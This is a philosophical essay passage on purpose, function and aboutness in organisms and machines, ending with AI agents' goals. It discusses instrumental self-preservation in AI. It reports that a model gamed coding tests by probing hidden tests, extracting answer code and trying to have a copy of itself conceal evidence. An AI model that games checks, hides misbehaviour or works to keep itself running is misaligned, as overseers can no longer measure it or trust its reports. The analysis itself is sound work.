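If Dennett's argument succeeds, nobody can dismiss a machine's apparent beliefs just because engineers built it, since natural selection built us. The argument doesn't show that the coin detector or any particular computer has beliefs. Human aboutness would be derived, as the robot's is, but the robot can do a great deal that the coin detector can't.

If the argument that human aboutness is derived succeeded, it would also count against replacing explanation by purpose with explanation by belief and desire. Dennett says there can be no realism about meanings without realism about functions. On his view, an interpreter has to ask what a device is for to know whether its state is about quarters or quarter-balboas, and the same goes for people. When it is unsettled what something is for, ascribing beliefs to it cannot determine the answer.

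If Dennett's argument fails, the consequences for robots depend on where it fails. If natural selection has no aboutness to pass on, people may well have original aboutness, but we learn nothing new about robots, because the premise that artefacts have only derived aboutness is no better supported than before. If instead Dretske is right that artefacts can acquire functions by learning, some machines could have original aboutness too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that those who explain aboutness by causes already assume that a purely physical system can have it, so anyone who built a genuinely thinking robot would have to give some of its parts contents that don't depend on anyone's interpretation. No rebuttal of Dennett's argument shows by itself that such a robot is impossible.

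Even a robot with aboutness of its own might still have only the purpose the sleeper built it for, which is to keep her alive until 2401. If another robot persuades it to leave her behind, its new plan may really be about the journey ahead, and it may carry out that plan without any false beliefs, but it will have stopped doing what she built it to do.

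## Having a purpose and serving one: organisms and machines

If the sleeper's robot leaves her behind, someone might say that it now has a purpose of its own, or that it has malfunctioned in an unusually complex way. Many philosophers think that only organisms have purposes of their own. A knife is for cutting because people want to cut things, but an oak grows and heals its bark whether or not anyone wants an oak. If they are right, an oak has a kind of purpose without believing or desiring anything, and no list of beliefs and desires could replace that purpose. But they disagree about what an oak has that a machine lacks.

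### Kant's tree and watch

The German philosopher Immanuel Kant gave the classic answer in his *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790). According to Nahas, Kant thought that organisms and artefacts both have an intricate order that matter would be very unlikely to fall into by itself. We therefore tend to think of both as though somebody had planned them. But organisms also grow, repair themselves and reproduce, which no artefact could do.

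Kant called an organism a natural purpose, meaning a natural thing that is both cause and effect of itself. His example was a tree. It comes from another tree of the same species, and it grows by turning outside material into its own substance. Its parts also sustain one another. The trunk holds up the leaves and supplies them with water, and the leaves feed the trunk.

The parts of a watch also work for one another's sake, since the spring drives the wheels and the wheels move the hands. But the wheels don't make one another, and a watch that loses a wheel doesn't grow a new one. A watchmaker has to make the wheels and replace any that are lost.

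Kant thought that we have to investigate organisms as if they had purposes, but he considered this a rule for our inquiries and did not conclude that there really are purposes in nature. He also thought it absurd to hope for a Newton who could explain a blade of grass by laws that involved no intention. The biologist Ernst Haeckel later said that Darwin was that Newton.

Nahas separates the problem of how such intricate structures could arise from the problem of why some of them pursue goals. Many people think Darwin solved the first. The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr claimed in 1974 that genetics had solved the second, because organisms owe their goal-directedness to a genetic program produced by natural selection. But a chess computer also follows a program it didn't write. Mayr's answer makes organisms look more like artefacts and doesn't explain why an oak's purposes should be its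 own.

### What is at stake for a torpedo

In his 1953 critique of cybernetics, Hans Jonas distinguished having a purpose from serving one. A torpedo that steers towards a ship serves the navy's purpose but has none of its own, because it makes no difference to the torpedo whether it hits the ship or runs out of fuel. An organism has to act to go on existing, so what it does matters to it.

Organisms differ most clearly from machines when both are inactive. A torpedo can lie in storage for ten years and still be the same torpedo, but a mouse will be dead if its heart and lungs stop for an hour.

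Some organisms are more like the torpedo in this respect. *Is Metabolism Necessary?* (Boden, 1998) discusses seeds and spores that have been frozen or buried for centuries. Some minimal chemical activity may continue inside them, but even if it had stopped entirely, we would not call a spore dead as long as it could start again. A frozen spore doesn't have to act to go on existing, so Jonas would have to say that nothing is at stake for it until it thaws, which is a tolerable consequence of his view.

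The claim that nothing but existence is ever at stake for anyone is harder to accept. A dying woman may care deeply about who inherits her house, though it won't affect how long she lives. Jonas could answer that she can care about the house only because she is a being that has to act to stay alive. On this reading, only a being that has to keep itself going can have purposes, but those purposes can be about anything. This version of his view is more plausible, but we can no longer use it to tell what any particular purpose is.

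Something can also have a purpose of its own while serving someone else's. A carthorse serves the carter's purpose and has its own reasons for stopping at a patch of grass. So people's use of a machine doesn't show that it has no purposes of its own. Jonas's argument depends on the claim that the machine has nothing to lose.

### The organisational account

In *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009) develop an idea much like Kant's into a definition of function. Like defenders of the selection account, they want to explain why a part exists by what it does. But they object that the selection account covers only a part's past, not what the part now contributes to its body.

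Their definition relies on what they call organisational closure. A system has it when the system's activity helps to keep up the conditions that the activity itself requires. They then say that a part has a function if and only if it meets three conditions:

1. The part contributes to maintaining the organisation of the system.
2. That organisation helps to produce and maintain the part.
3. The system is differentiated, which means that it produces distinct structures that contribute to its maintenance in different ways.

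A heart meets all three. It pumps blood, which carries nutrients to the cells, takes waste away, and helps keep the body's temperature and acidity stable. The body built the heart and supplies what it needs to keep beating. The body also produces other parts, such as the lungs and kidneys, that contribute in other ways. So the heart's function is to pump blood.

This also answers Cummins's point that a structure has to exist before it can perform its function. A heart does have to exist before its first beat, but it still exists today partly because it pumped yesterday. Mossio and colleagues think the same loop explains what a heart is supposed to do. It is supposed to do whatever the organisation requires, because otherwise the organisation would cease to exist, and the heart with it.

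The fan in a data-centre server helps to keep the server running, because without it the processor would overheat and a safety circuit would shut the machine down. But a factory made the fan, and a technician replaces it when its bearing wears out. The server didn't produce its processor or power supply either. So the fan fails the second condition, and the server as a whole fails the third.

The fan's spinning is a less clear case, because Mossio and colleagues allow that processes, as well as parts, can have functions. The server's current makes the fan spin, and the spinning keeps the server running and supplying the current. But this loop only keeps the machine running; it doesn't maintain the parts. The fan and the processor would remain intact if the server were unplugged, whereas a heart soon decays in a dead body.

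A larger loop does include the fan itself. The fan keeps the server running, and the firm that owns the server earns money from it and spends some of that money on new fans. The firm and its staff might meet all three conditions. The fan would then have a function for the firm but not for the server, which fits the ordinary view that a machine's purposes belong to the people who use it. Mossio and colleagues leave artefacts for later work, but they already accept loops that run through society. They say that heart sounds might have a secondary function because doctors use them to keep patients alive, and that noses may have one in supporting glasses. Primary functions belong to the simpler organisation, in which noses warm and moisten the air.

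The definition is stricter about artefacts inside the body, such as pacemakers. Boden mentions pacemakers among the devices that can be crucial to a person although no metabolism builds or maintains them. A pacemaker helps maintain a differentiated system that did not produce it, so in Mossio and colleagues' terms it is useful but not functional, like oxygen, food and gravity. This is odd, because a pacemaker that stops working has failed, whereas oxygen can't fail at anything.

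The malformed heart is a harder case for Mossio and colleagues. They call it dysfunctional because the body produces it but it doesn't help maintain the body. Yet on their account, a part has a function only if it does help. They answer that functions belong to types of part within classes of system, and human beings are a class in which hearts pump. But they identify each class by a minimal set of processes that its members must carry out, and they say that no human being is viable without pumping. A baby whose heart has never pumped then seems not to belong to the class. The selection account avoids this difficulty because it classifies the baby's heart by its ancestry.

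The organisational account does better with Swampman. He has no ancestors, but his body starts to maintain his heart as soon as the heart starts to beat, so pumping soon becomes its function.

### Candle flames

A candle flame keeps itself going. It stays hot enough to burn wax vapour, vaporises more wax, and creates a current of air that draws in oxygen and carries off the waste gases. Mossio and colleagues accept that this is organisational closure, but they deny that any component of the flame has a function, because the components all contribute to a single pattern, the flame, in ways that nobody can distinguish.

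Their own description makes this hard to maintain, since it lists three contributions. The flame produces both the air current and the pool of melted wax, which are in different places and do different things. If they count as distinct structures, the flame is differentiated. *Closure of constraints as a theoretical model* takes up the philosopher Justin Garson's related objection that closure applies to many simple systems that nobody regards as alive. It proposes treating closure as a scientific model that aims at generality. This may well be how biologists should use the idea. But if a scientist can choose how finely to divide a flame, then whether the flame has functions depends partly on her choice, and Searle could reply that this is what he had argued.

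The requirement that a system be differentiated applies to functions, which leaves a more basic problem for an account of purpose. Mossio and colleagues hold that closure alone is enough for goals and norms, and that the goals of a self-maintaining system are the states in which it can go on existing. Requiring closure excludes Bedau's marble, which does nothing to maintain the bowl, but not the flame, which would have the goal of continuing to burn even if no part of it had a function.

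We could exclude the flame by requiring feedback again. A bacterium that runs short of sugar can swim to where there is more, but a flame that runs short of wax shrinks and goes out. So we might say that a system has a purpose of its own only if it maintains itself and changes its behaviour when something threatens its existence. The thermostat would fail this test too, since a cold room doesn't threaten its existence.

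Even this leaves it unclear why continuing to exist should be the standard. Mossio and colleagues say that a self-maintaining system "must" behave in certain ways because otherwise it would stop existing. In the same sense, a hurricane must stay over warm water, but nobody thinks a hurricane has gone wrong when it drifts inland and dies out. This "must" refers only to what existing requires, so it doesn't follow that the hurricane ought to exist, or that anything is better for it if it does.

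### Dying salmon and smokers

Pacific salmon swim up rivers to spawn and then die. Spawning does nothing to maintain the salmon, so it seems to have no function on the organisational account. Mossio and colleagues accept this for the individual fish. They suggest that each organism belongs to a larger system, such as a line of descent, that maintains itself by producing new individuals. Spawning would have a function in that system. They admitted in 2009 that nobody had yet worked out a theory of such systems. Saborido, Mossio and Moreno took up the subject in *Biological Organization and Cross-Generation Functions* (2011).

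This may be a good account of what a salmon's eggs are for, but it has an awkward consequence as an account of purpose. If spawning has a purpose only for the line of descent, then the salmon struggling upriver is serving a purpose that isn't its own, much as the torpedo serves the navy's. Jonas wanted to contrast animals with torpedoes, but on this account the contrast disappears when the animal is trying hardest.

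People provide plainer examples of purposes that don't aid survival. A smoker who goes out in the rain to buy cigarettes has a purpose, although smoking harms her. A stamp collector has one too, although stamps make no difference to his survival. The organisational account concerns the functions of parts, so neither example refutes it, but it doesn't explain what these people are doing. Taylor's account easily explains both. The smoker, for instance, goes out because she wants a cigarette and believes that the shop is open. Ascribing a belief and a desire explains actions like these better than asking what keeps the body alive.

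### Purposes that arise from habits

In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama try to explain such purposes in terms of organisation. They accept that body parts have functions because the rest of the body relies on them. But they argue that an animal's behaviour has its own organisation, which the body supports and which has its own conditions for survival.

The simplest case is a single habit. Barandiaran and Rama compare it to a riverbed. Water deepens the bed it flows through, so more water flows there. Similarly, performing a habit strengthens the nerve connections and muscles that support it, and people often rearrange their surroundings in ways that make it easier to repeat, as when a smoker keeps an ashtray on her desk. The habit therefore maintains itself, but Barandiaran and Rama say that a habit on its own is more like a parasite than a subject. A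 subject with norms of its own exists only when many habits depend on one another, so that performing one can help or damage the rest.

On their account, goals are temporary patterns within this web that guide simpler movements and serve as means to one another. Barandiaran and Rama set three minimal requirements for goal-directed behaviour. The animal has to start an action in relation to the goal. While acting, it has to compensate for disturbances or try other ways of reaching the goal. Finally, it has to end the action in a way that makes sense given the goal, by registering success and moving on, by persisting, or by giving up coherently.

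Barandiaran and Rama apply this to the A-not-B error, which the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget described. An infant repeatedly finds a toy in one place, A, then watches someone hide it in another, B, but still reaches for A. One could explain this by saying that the infant thinks the toy is at A. They hold that the infant's behaviour is genuinely goal-directed and that the error is a breakdown of coordination among goals and patterns of movement. If this is right, behaviour can go wrong by its own standard before anyone ascribes a false belief, and purpose comes before belief in the order of explanation.

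The three requirements are not enough by themselves, since a thermostat arguably meets all of them. But a thermostat has only one routine and no other habits that its switching could strengthen or damage, so the account relies mainly on the idea of a self-maintaining web to exclude it.

This idea works well for the stamp collector, since his evenings, friendships and furniture may all depend on the stamps. The smoker is a harder case. Suppose half her routines include cigarettes and she sincerely wants to stop. Stopping would disrupt her web of habits, at least for a while, so by this standard it might count as a mistake. Barandiaran and Rama could reply that cigarettes also threaten the body on which all her habits depend. But that reply can look doubtful if she is still smoking cheerfully at ninety.

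They describe the web of habits as depending on a living body and contributing to it. Still, a robot could in principle have habits that grow stronger with use and depend on one another. If the web makes an agent's goals its own, it isn't obvious that the robot would also need to be alive to have goals of its own.

### Robots that look after themselves

Boden, a British philosopher and cognitive scientist, asked whether anything could be alive without metabolism. She was asking about life, not purpose, but the three senses of "metabolism" she distinguished help show how far a machine can maintain itself.

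In the weakest sense, a thing metabolises if it needs energy to exist, as computer programs do. The ecologist Tom Ray created strings of code that copied themselves, competed for computer memory and evolved, and he regarded them as a form of life. They needed energy, since they would vanish if somebody unplugged the computers.

In a stronger sense of metabolism, each individual has its own supply of energy, which it uses for its activities. Around 1950, the neurophysiologist Grey Walter built two robot "tortoises", Elmer and Elsie, which moved around the floor and periodically stopped to recharge their batteries. Boden accepts that such robots would be alive if metabolism meant only having and using an energy supply of one's own.

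But biologists mean something stronger by metabolism, which for them includes using energy to build and maintain the body. Elsie could recharge the battery but could not make a new one or replace a worn wheel. Boden concludes that robots like this don't really have bodies, because a body in her sense is something that a living system creates and maintains.

Simulating a metabolism doesn't give a machine a real one. In the computer game *Creatures*, small simulated animals called norns have 255 simulated chemicals, which model hunger, poisons and the immune system. Players become fond of norns, and some grieve when they die. But a norn contains no glucose, and Boden denies that it metabolises anything. The same goes for Milan Zeleny's computer model from the 1970s, in which simulated molecules form a membrane and repair it when it breaks, but only within the simulation.

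Boden allows that future artefacts might be alive if they maintained themselves by an exotic chemistry, perhaps one not based on carbon. She holds that metabolism in the strong sense requires interlocking biochemical processes, but the organisational account has no such requirement. Suppose a robot collected scrap metal, made its own spare parts and fitted them before the old ones failed. Each part would help to maintain the robot, the robot would produce each part, and the parts would do different jobs. By the three conditions, the parts would have functions for the robot, whatever its builder wanted.

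There are two ways to resist this. The first is to point out that Mossio and colleagues had in mind systems that need a constant flow of energy and matter to hold together, as flames and cells do. A steel arm keeps its shape without energy, so the robot would not fall apart if it stopped for a year. But it would eventually rust, and a frozen spore can stay dormant for much longer than a year, so this seems to be a difference of degree. The second is to deny that self-maintenance gives anything a purpose, even an organism. The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela took this view, even though their theory of autopoiesis describes living things as producing themselves. They held that the word "function" properly applies only to what people design. If they were right, neither the robot nor an oak would have purposes.

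### The missing agent

Nahas argues that comparing organisms with machines is the wrong place to start. He quotes the philosopher Michael Ruse, who wrote in 1981 that the "artifact model is the key to biological teleology". On this view, biologists treat a leaf-tailed gecko as if somebody had designed it to look like a leaf, and talk of purpose in biology means nothing more than this. Nahas finds versions of the same approach in cybernetics and in Mayr's genetic program. He objects that a goal has to belong to an agent, and that these theories describe mechanisms without identifying whose goals the mechanisms serve.

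Nahas argues that a statement of function explains why something takes part in a goal-directed activity and so contributes to an agent's goal. The server's fan has a function because it contributes to what the firm is trying to do. We therefore need the idea of an agent with goals before we can understand what an artefact is for. If so, explaining an agent's goals by comparing the agent to an artefact would be circular.

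This is a good objection to anyone who says that organisms have purposes only in the way that artefacts do. It is less effective against the selection account, on which hearts have functions although no agent selected them. Nahas would say that the heart's function really comes from the animal's goals, to which pumping contributes.

The answer therefore depends on what an agent is, and Nahas discusses two recent accounts. The autonomy theory, which includes the work of Mossio and his colleagues, explains agency by self-maintenance. Nahas thinks it explains much about the physical basis of purpose but limits too narrowly what purposes can explain, and he lists action, artefacts and norms among its problems. The ecological account starts from the observable fact that organisms pursue goals in their surroundings, and it explains more about those goals, but it risks leaving unclear which things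 it applies to.

Nahas builds on the ecological account. He proposes that an agent is a system that pursues a way of life, meaning that its many goal-directed activities fit together over its life cycle. This suits the salmon much better than self-maintenance does, because swimming upriver to spawn is part of how salmon live, even though it kills them. It also lets organisms without beliefs, such as oaks, have purposes, since they too have a way of life.

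However, "pursues" already implies purpose, so the proposal describes agents better than it explains how anything becomes one. Nor does it readily settle whether machines are agents. The sleeper's robot also has many goal-directed activities that fit together. If an observer can tell by watching that a gecko pursues a way of life, it is hard to see what she would find missing in the robot, unless she already assumes that an agent must be an organism.

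### Ends that people impose

Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, uses Aristotle to defend that assumption for artificial intelligence. Aristotle held that natural things contain a source of their own characteristic changes and that artefacts do not. An oak grows and reproduces because of what it is. A wooden bed can burn or rot because it is wood, but being a bed doesn't make it do anything. Its purpose, being slept on, comes from the people who make and use it.

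Fourie groups advanced AI systems with the bed. Their ends, such as earning a high reward in training or serving users, come from the people who design, train and deploy them. He grants that these systems may have rich internal dynamics and even modify themselves, but he thinks they do so within ends that others have set. He also points out that an AI system is an artefact made of other artefacts. Chips are the material for a computing system, which is the material for a trained model, which is the material for a service that an institution runs. People may impose a different end at each level, and these ends can conflict.

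Fourie uses this to explain why an AI system might protect itself. Aristotle observed that some things are necessary only given an end. For example, a saw has to be made of something hard to cut wood. Likewise, a system may have to keep running and obtain resources to complete a long task. Researchers call such aims instrumental goals. Fourie holds that they follow from the imposed end and the circumstances, so people should expect to manage them rather than eliminate them like faults.

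This bears on Jonas's distinction because a machine that acts to stay in existence seems to have something at stake. The sleeper's robot might repair itself for two hundred years, but only because she needs a working robot. An oak doesn't stay alive in order to do a task that somebody has set it. So self-maintenance isn't enough for a purpose of one's own if it is there for somebody else's sake. That gives Fourie a better answer to the robot that makes its own spare parts than pointing out that the robot is made of steel.

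But something with imposed ends can have other ends too. People bred and trained sheepdogs to herd, yet a sheepdog also has purposes that no shepherd gave it. Fourie would attribute this to a dog's being a natural thing with its own source of change. He denies that AI systems have such a source because he classifies them as artefacts, but that follows only if nothing people make could come to have one. Fourie himself cites research on systems that pursue goals other than the reward used in training. Nobody chose those goals, so anyone who calls them imposed has to say who or what imposed them.

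## What AI agents are for and what they want

It is hard to say who imposed an AI system's goal, partly because "its goal" can mean three different things. For example, a firm might use an AI agent to repair faults in its software. The agent consists of a language model, which produces text, and a program that runs any commands in the text and returns the results to the model. The firm wants code that works. The company that built the model trained it on programming problems and rewarded it whenever its code passed a set of automatic tests. An engineer who watches the agent may predict it best by assuming it wants the tests to pass.

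The agent's derived purpose is to do what the firm wants. The behaviour that training rewarded is closer to a function on the selection account, if training counts as selection. Dennett's intentional stance ascribes to the agent whatever goal best predicts its behaviour. These three usually coincide, because working code passes tests. But suppose the agent finds a way to read the tests and writes code that returns the expected answers without repairing anything. It has then done what training rewarded and what the engineer predicted, but not what the firm wanted.

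### Where a system's function could come from

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, ask what gives the outputs of AI systems their meaning. Their main example is SmartCredit, an imaginary neural network that gives a loan applicant called Lucie a score of 550. They ask what would make its output a claim that Lucie is high risk, rather than just a name beside a label. They suggest that a state makes such a claim if its function is to produce judgements that guide action. SmartCredit must then have functions, and they list three possible sources for these without arguing for any.

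One source of an AI agent's purpose is its designers' intentions. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* argues that a language model's use of a name is not part of the chain of human uses that gives the name its reference, but that the designers' intentions can still make the output meaningful. Appealing to these intentions works well for a program with a single job. It is less helpful for the inner states of a large network, because the designers never thought about most of them.

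Another candidate for a system's function is whatever promotes its own survival, as with a wasp. Cappelen and Dever say that this would need a more abstract notion of survival but don't supply one. For a commercial model, survival would most obviously mean that the company keeps running it. If customers keep paying for a model that flatters them, flattery would then be one of its functions, even if the developers had tried to remove it. Unlike the selection account, this one concerns what keeps the system going, not how it came to be as it is. It also faces Jonas's objection to the torpedo, since a model in storage doesn't have to do anything to remain the same model.

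The last candidate is the combination of people and machine. SmartCredit would have its function as part of the bank, much as a server's fan has a function for the firm that owns the server. Cappelen and Dever would choose among the three by asking which notion of purpose gives the system's interpreters the most knowledge. Searle could accept this, because it makes the system's function depend partly on its observers.

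Cappelen and Dever's story about another bank program shows why we can't simply infer a system's goal from its training. A programmer first trains the program to spot loans that borrowers won't repay, then changes the feedback so that it learns to avoid losing money. Suppose the old version misses four defaults a year, each on a loan of $100,000, and the new one misses ten, each on a loan of $5,000. If the bank recovers nothing, its losses fall from $400,000 to $50,000. The new version is worse at detecting defaults overall but much better at detecting costly ones. Cappelen and Dever suggest that it may not be making more mistakes, because its "yes" now means something else.

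Finally, the programmer uses the bank's overall financial health as the feedback. Profits rise, but she no longer knows what the program is looking for. Cappelen and Dever compare saying that it looks for loans that will improve the bank's finances to a human adviser saying that he picks loans that are good for the bank. His answer tells us why he looks for some feature but not which feature it is. It is easy to make the same mistake about language models. If training rewarded a model for passing tests, that helps explain whatever aims it now has, but it doesn't follow that the model aims to pass tests, still less to get rewards.

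### Whether training is selection

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights, the numbers that set how strongly one part affects the next. For each example, a program measures the error in the network's output, calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the error, and makes those changes. This procedure is called gradient descent. In a language model's first stage of training, it raises the probability the model assigns to the word that actually comes next in existing texts.

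A proper function requires selection over alternatives. In nature, the alternatives are real animals, some of which leave more offspring than others. But gradient descent adjusts one network, and most of the alternatives exist only in the calculation. Anyone who thinks selection requires a population of reproducing competitors will therefore deny that gradient descent gives weights proper functions.

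That seems too strict. The selection account was meant to capture things that are there because of what they do, and this is often true of weights. If some weights come to detect the end of a quotation, they have their values because detecting it reduced the error. Dretske's account of learning doesn't need a population either. Later stages of training often look more like ordinary selection, since the model produces several actual answers to a problem and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The proposal also doesn't give everything in the network a function, since some weights barely affect the error and stay close to their random starting values.

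It is harder to say which function training gives. Suppose a tiny stop-sign detector has two inputs, one for redness and one for having eight sides, and each input is either 1 or 0. The detector multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and blinks if the total is above 0.5. Every stop sign in the training pictures is red and eight-sided, and nothing else in them is red or eight-sided. The training target is a total of 1 for a stop sign and 0 for anything else. For each stop sign, gradient descent raises both weights equally, until they add up to 1. If the random starting weights are 0.2 for redness and 0 for shape, both rise by 0.4 and end at 0.6 and 0.4. The detector will then blink at a red balloon but not at a stop sign painted white. If the starting weights were swapped, it would blink at the white sign but not at the balloon.

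Both versions finished the same training without errors. Cappelen and Dever point out that two real networks trained on the same data may also be detecting quite different properties. They also discuss adversarial perturbations, changes to a picture, sometimes too small for people to see, that cause a network to classify it differently. They point out that this is misclassification only if the network was really a stop-sign detector. On Millikan's theory it probably was, because its blinking reduced the error only when it coincided with stop signs. Neander's theory ties content to the visible features that the system learned to respond to, so it is less clear that the balloon fools the detector. Even if Millikan is right, someone who wants to predict what the detector will do next needs to know about the 0.6.

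### From text to the world

A language model adds another ambiguity because it is trained on text. A state that helps it continue a story about a cat might be about cats or only about the word "cat".

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that some models' states are about the world. The vectors in the title are the lists of numbers these models use to represent words. The authors distinguish five things that writers call grounding, including connections to perception and movement and connections among representations. They argue that referential grounding, a state's connection to the thing it is about, is the kind that matters for aboutness. On their teleosemantic account, the state must carry information about the thing, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. Information about cats reaches the model through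 people who saw cats and wrote about them.

They think the case is strongest for models that have had reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. This training might matter because a model that learns only to predict text does well by repeating a common error wherever writers make it. If raters check the facts, the model does better by saying that Canberra is the capital of Australia, however many people write that it is Sydney. A state in the model that tracks which city is the capital would then exist because it matched the world.

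However, raters reward answers they believe, whether or not the answers are true, so the state's function might be to match the raters' opinions. The frog raises the same problem, with food in place of approval. Agents that use tools may be less prone to it, because whether a program crashes doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. In a later post on their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière note that language models have increasingly been built into such systems since 2023.

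Their original paper also argues that cameras and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for referential grounding. It does not claim that models understand anything or know what they mean, so someone could accept the paper's whole argument and still agree with Searle about understanding.

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, objects that talk of causes, selection and functions gives us only another concept about grounding, when a model needs grounding itself. He says language can only produce such concepts. This is a weak objection because it applies to every theory. Stomachs digest food even though a theory of digestion doesn't. Coelho Mollo and Millière need the model to meet their two conditions, but their description of those conditions doesn't have to provide the grounding.

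### Beliefs and desires

A state can be about Canberra without being a belief, just as a word in a book can. Lederman and Mahowald take up this comparison in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024). If a model is like a library, it passes on what people have written and needs no attitudes of its own. They argue that this view has difficulty explaining how models can use new names for new things. Suppose a user describes five unnamed rocks and asks a model to name each one and say which is heaviest. No one has used these names for these rocks before, so the names can't get their reference from earlier writers. Lederman and Mahowald argue that it is easier to explain such behaviour by ascribing beliefs, desires and intentions to the model than by the details of how it works. For interpretationists, who share Dennett's view of belief, that is direct evidence that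 the model has them.

The argument depends heavily on interpretationism. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes the philosopher David Chalmers making the same conditional claim, that language models plausibly have beliefs and desires if interpretationism is correct. Anyone persuaded by Block's lookup table will reject interpretationism and learn nothing from the rock example. It is also possible that the user's request gives the new names their reference, in which case the model's intentions aren't needed.

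*AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that AI agents have beliefs and desires, including on the view that these are dispositions to behave in certain ways. Its example comes from a simulation by Park and colleagues in which language models control a group of characters. The researchers included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party in one character's description. These agents record what they observe and consider their goals when deciding whether to pay attention to something new. The stored goal therefore affects what the agent notices and does, and an observer who ascribes to it a desire for a party will predict its behavior well. The example is persuasive because the goal is written down in English, but it is little evidence about whether an agent could have a purpose of its own, since the researchers wrote the goal.

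Other language models don't come with a sentence that states what they want. In *What are large language models doing?*, Frankish (2024) observes that if people produced similar text, we would assume that they wanted to be cooperative and believed what they wrote. He asks which beliefs and desires, if any, motivate a model. This is hard to answer because the same model can be a chess tutor for one user and a villain in another's story. We could ascribe different desires to it in each conversation, or a single desire to play whatever part the user asks for, and we would often predict the same words either way.

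Some opponents also object that wanting something requires a capacity for pleasure and displeasure, or that a believer must be able to change its mind when the evidence changes. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* denies that models have the intentions needed for meaningful speech, and rejects the reply that a model could defer to human speakers. The requirement about evidence seems the most useful of these because researchers can test it. When an agent changes its plan after reading an error message, that at least resembles revising a belief.

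### Looking inside, and offering incentives

Many philosophers think that a believer must also have inner states of the right kind. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) therefore ask both whether a model has internal representations and whether it has dispositions to act. They survey informational, causal, structural and teleosemantic theories of representation and argue that language models meet the key conditions. Chalmers has proposed a research programme, propositional interpretability, that would look inside a model for attitudes such as "I want to win" as well as concepts such as "bridge" (The Decoder).

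Researchers can train a simple program, called a probe, to read a fact from a model's internal numbers, such as whether the model is taking a test. If the probe succeeds, the information is there, but the model may not use it. Better evidence comes from changing those numbers and seeing whether the model then acts as though it weren't taking a test. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* makes the general point in its title that interpreting a system requires studying its behavior. An inner state is a desire at least partly because of what it leads the system to do.

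*Do LLMs Have Desires?* tests the connection between what models say they prefer and what they do. The experimenters repeatedly asked a range of recent models to choose between two outcomes, and the choices revealed coherent preferences. Because people's desires usually also move them to make an effort, the experimenters then wanted to use the preferred outcomes as incentives. They needed tasks where extra effort would show. A heavy-handed instruction to try hard did not improve scores on three standard tests, GPQA, AIME 2024 and LiveCodeBench, apparently because the models already do their best on them. It did improve persuasive essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese into English, as judged by a panel of language models, so the experimenters used these tasks to test the incentives.

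Offering a model an outcome it ranks highly, and checking whether it then translates more carefully, tests desire better than a questionnaire does. If the translation improves, the ranking affects the model's behavior in some of the ways a desire would. If it doesn't, the model may have no such desire, but it may also disbelieve the offer, or its training may have taught it to make the same effort for everybody. As with the chess program, we can't test a desire without assuming something about belief.

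### A model that cheated on its test

On 26 June 2026, the AI evaluator METR (2026) published an attempt to estimate the 50 per cent time horizon of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of the tasks that the model completes half the time, measured by how long they take people, not by how long the model can keep running (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR used over 100 coding tasks, which take people anything from a few minutes to a day.

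METR detected more cheating in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR normally counts cheating attempts as failures, which gave an estimated time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95 per cent confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Discarding the attempts gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours), and counting them as successes gave over 270 hours, far beyond what the tasks can reliably measure. Transformer compares the lowest figure with the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and the highest with nearly seven weeks of full-time human work.

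An invented example shows how scoring can matter this much. Suppose a model tries a long task ten times, solving it honestly three times, cheating four times and failing three times. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 70 per cent if it counts as success, and 50 per cent if the cheating attempts are discarded, since that leaves three successes in six attempts. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate crosses 50 per cent, so this task is beyond the model's horizon under the first rule, within it under the second and exactly at it under the third. If the model had cheated all ten times, discarding those attempts would leave nothing to count. METR had this problem with several of its most informative long tasks.

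METR defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows, instead of solving the task within the expected constraints. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to find out about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

The definition doesn't mention what the model believed or wanted. Whether something is a bug depends on how the test should work, and whether a strategy breaks the rules depends on what rules people have set. If a model had found the hidden source code and mistaken it for part of the instructions, we would hardly say it cheated, but METR would still have good reason not to count the result. METR wants to know which software tasks the model can do, and copying an answer doesn't show that. Someone testing whether the model could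 get round restrictions would count the same attempts as successes, so the decision to mark them as failures depends on the purpose of the test.

The model's aims matter more when we infer its ability from those failures. A student who copies an answer hasn't shown whether she can solve the problem. If GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on tasks it could have solved honestly, the 11.3-hour figure is too low. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as robust. It concluded that the model's abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art, relying partly on other test scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend.

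The hypotheses that the model wants to solve the problem and that it wants to pass the test usually predict the same behaviour. A task with a loophole separates them, as the lamp separated two goals of the thermostat, and here the model's behaviour often fit the second. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the model also tried to cover its tracks. In incidents that OpenAI reported to METR, the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. A desire to pass doesn't explain this by itself. The concealment makes more sense if the model also represents, in some way, that people would object. But METR thinks that the wording of prompts and tasks can influence how often models cheat, so the desire to pass may not be fixed and may arise only in certain circumstances.

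Whether the model was malfunctioning is a separate question. If training rewarded passing tests by any means, it may have selected for exploiting them, in which case the model wasn't malfunctioning on the selection account. OpenAI can still call the behavior a fault because it doesn't want the model to exploit tests.

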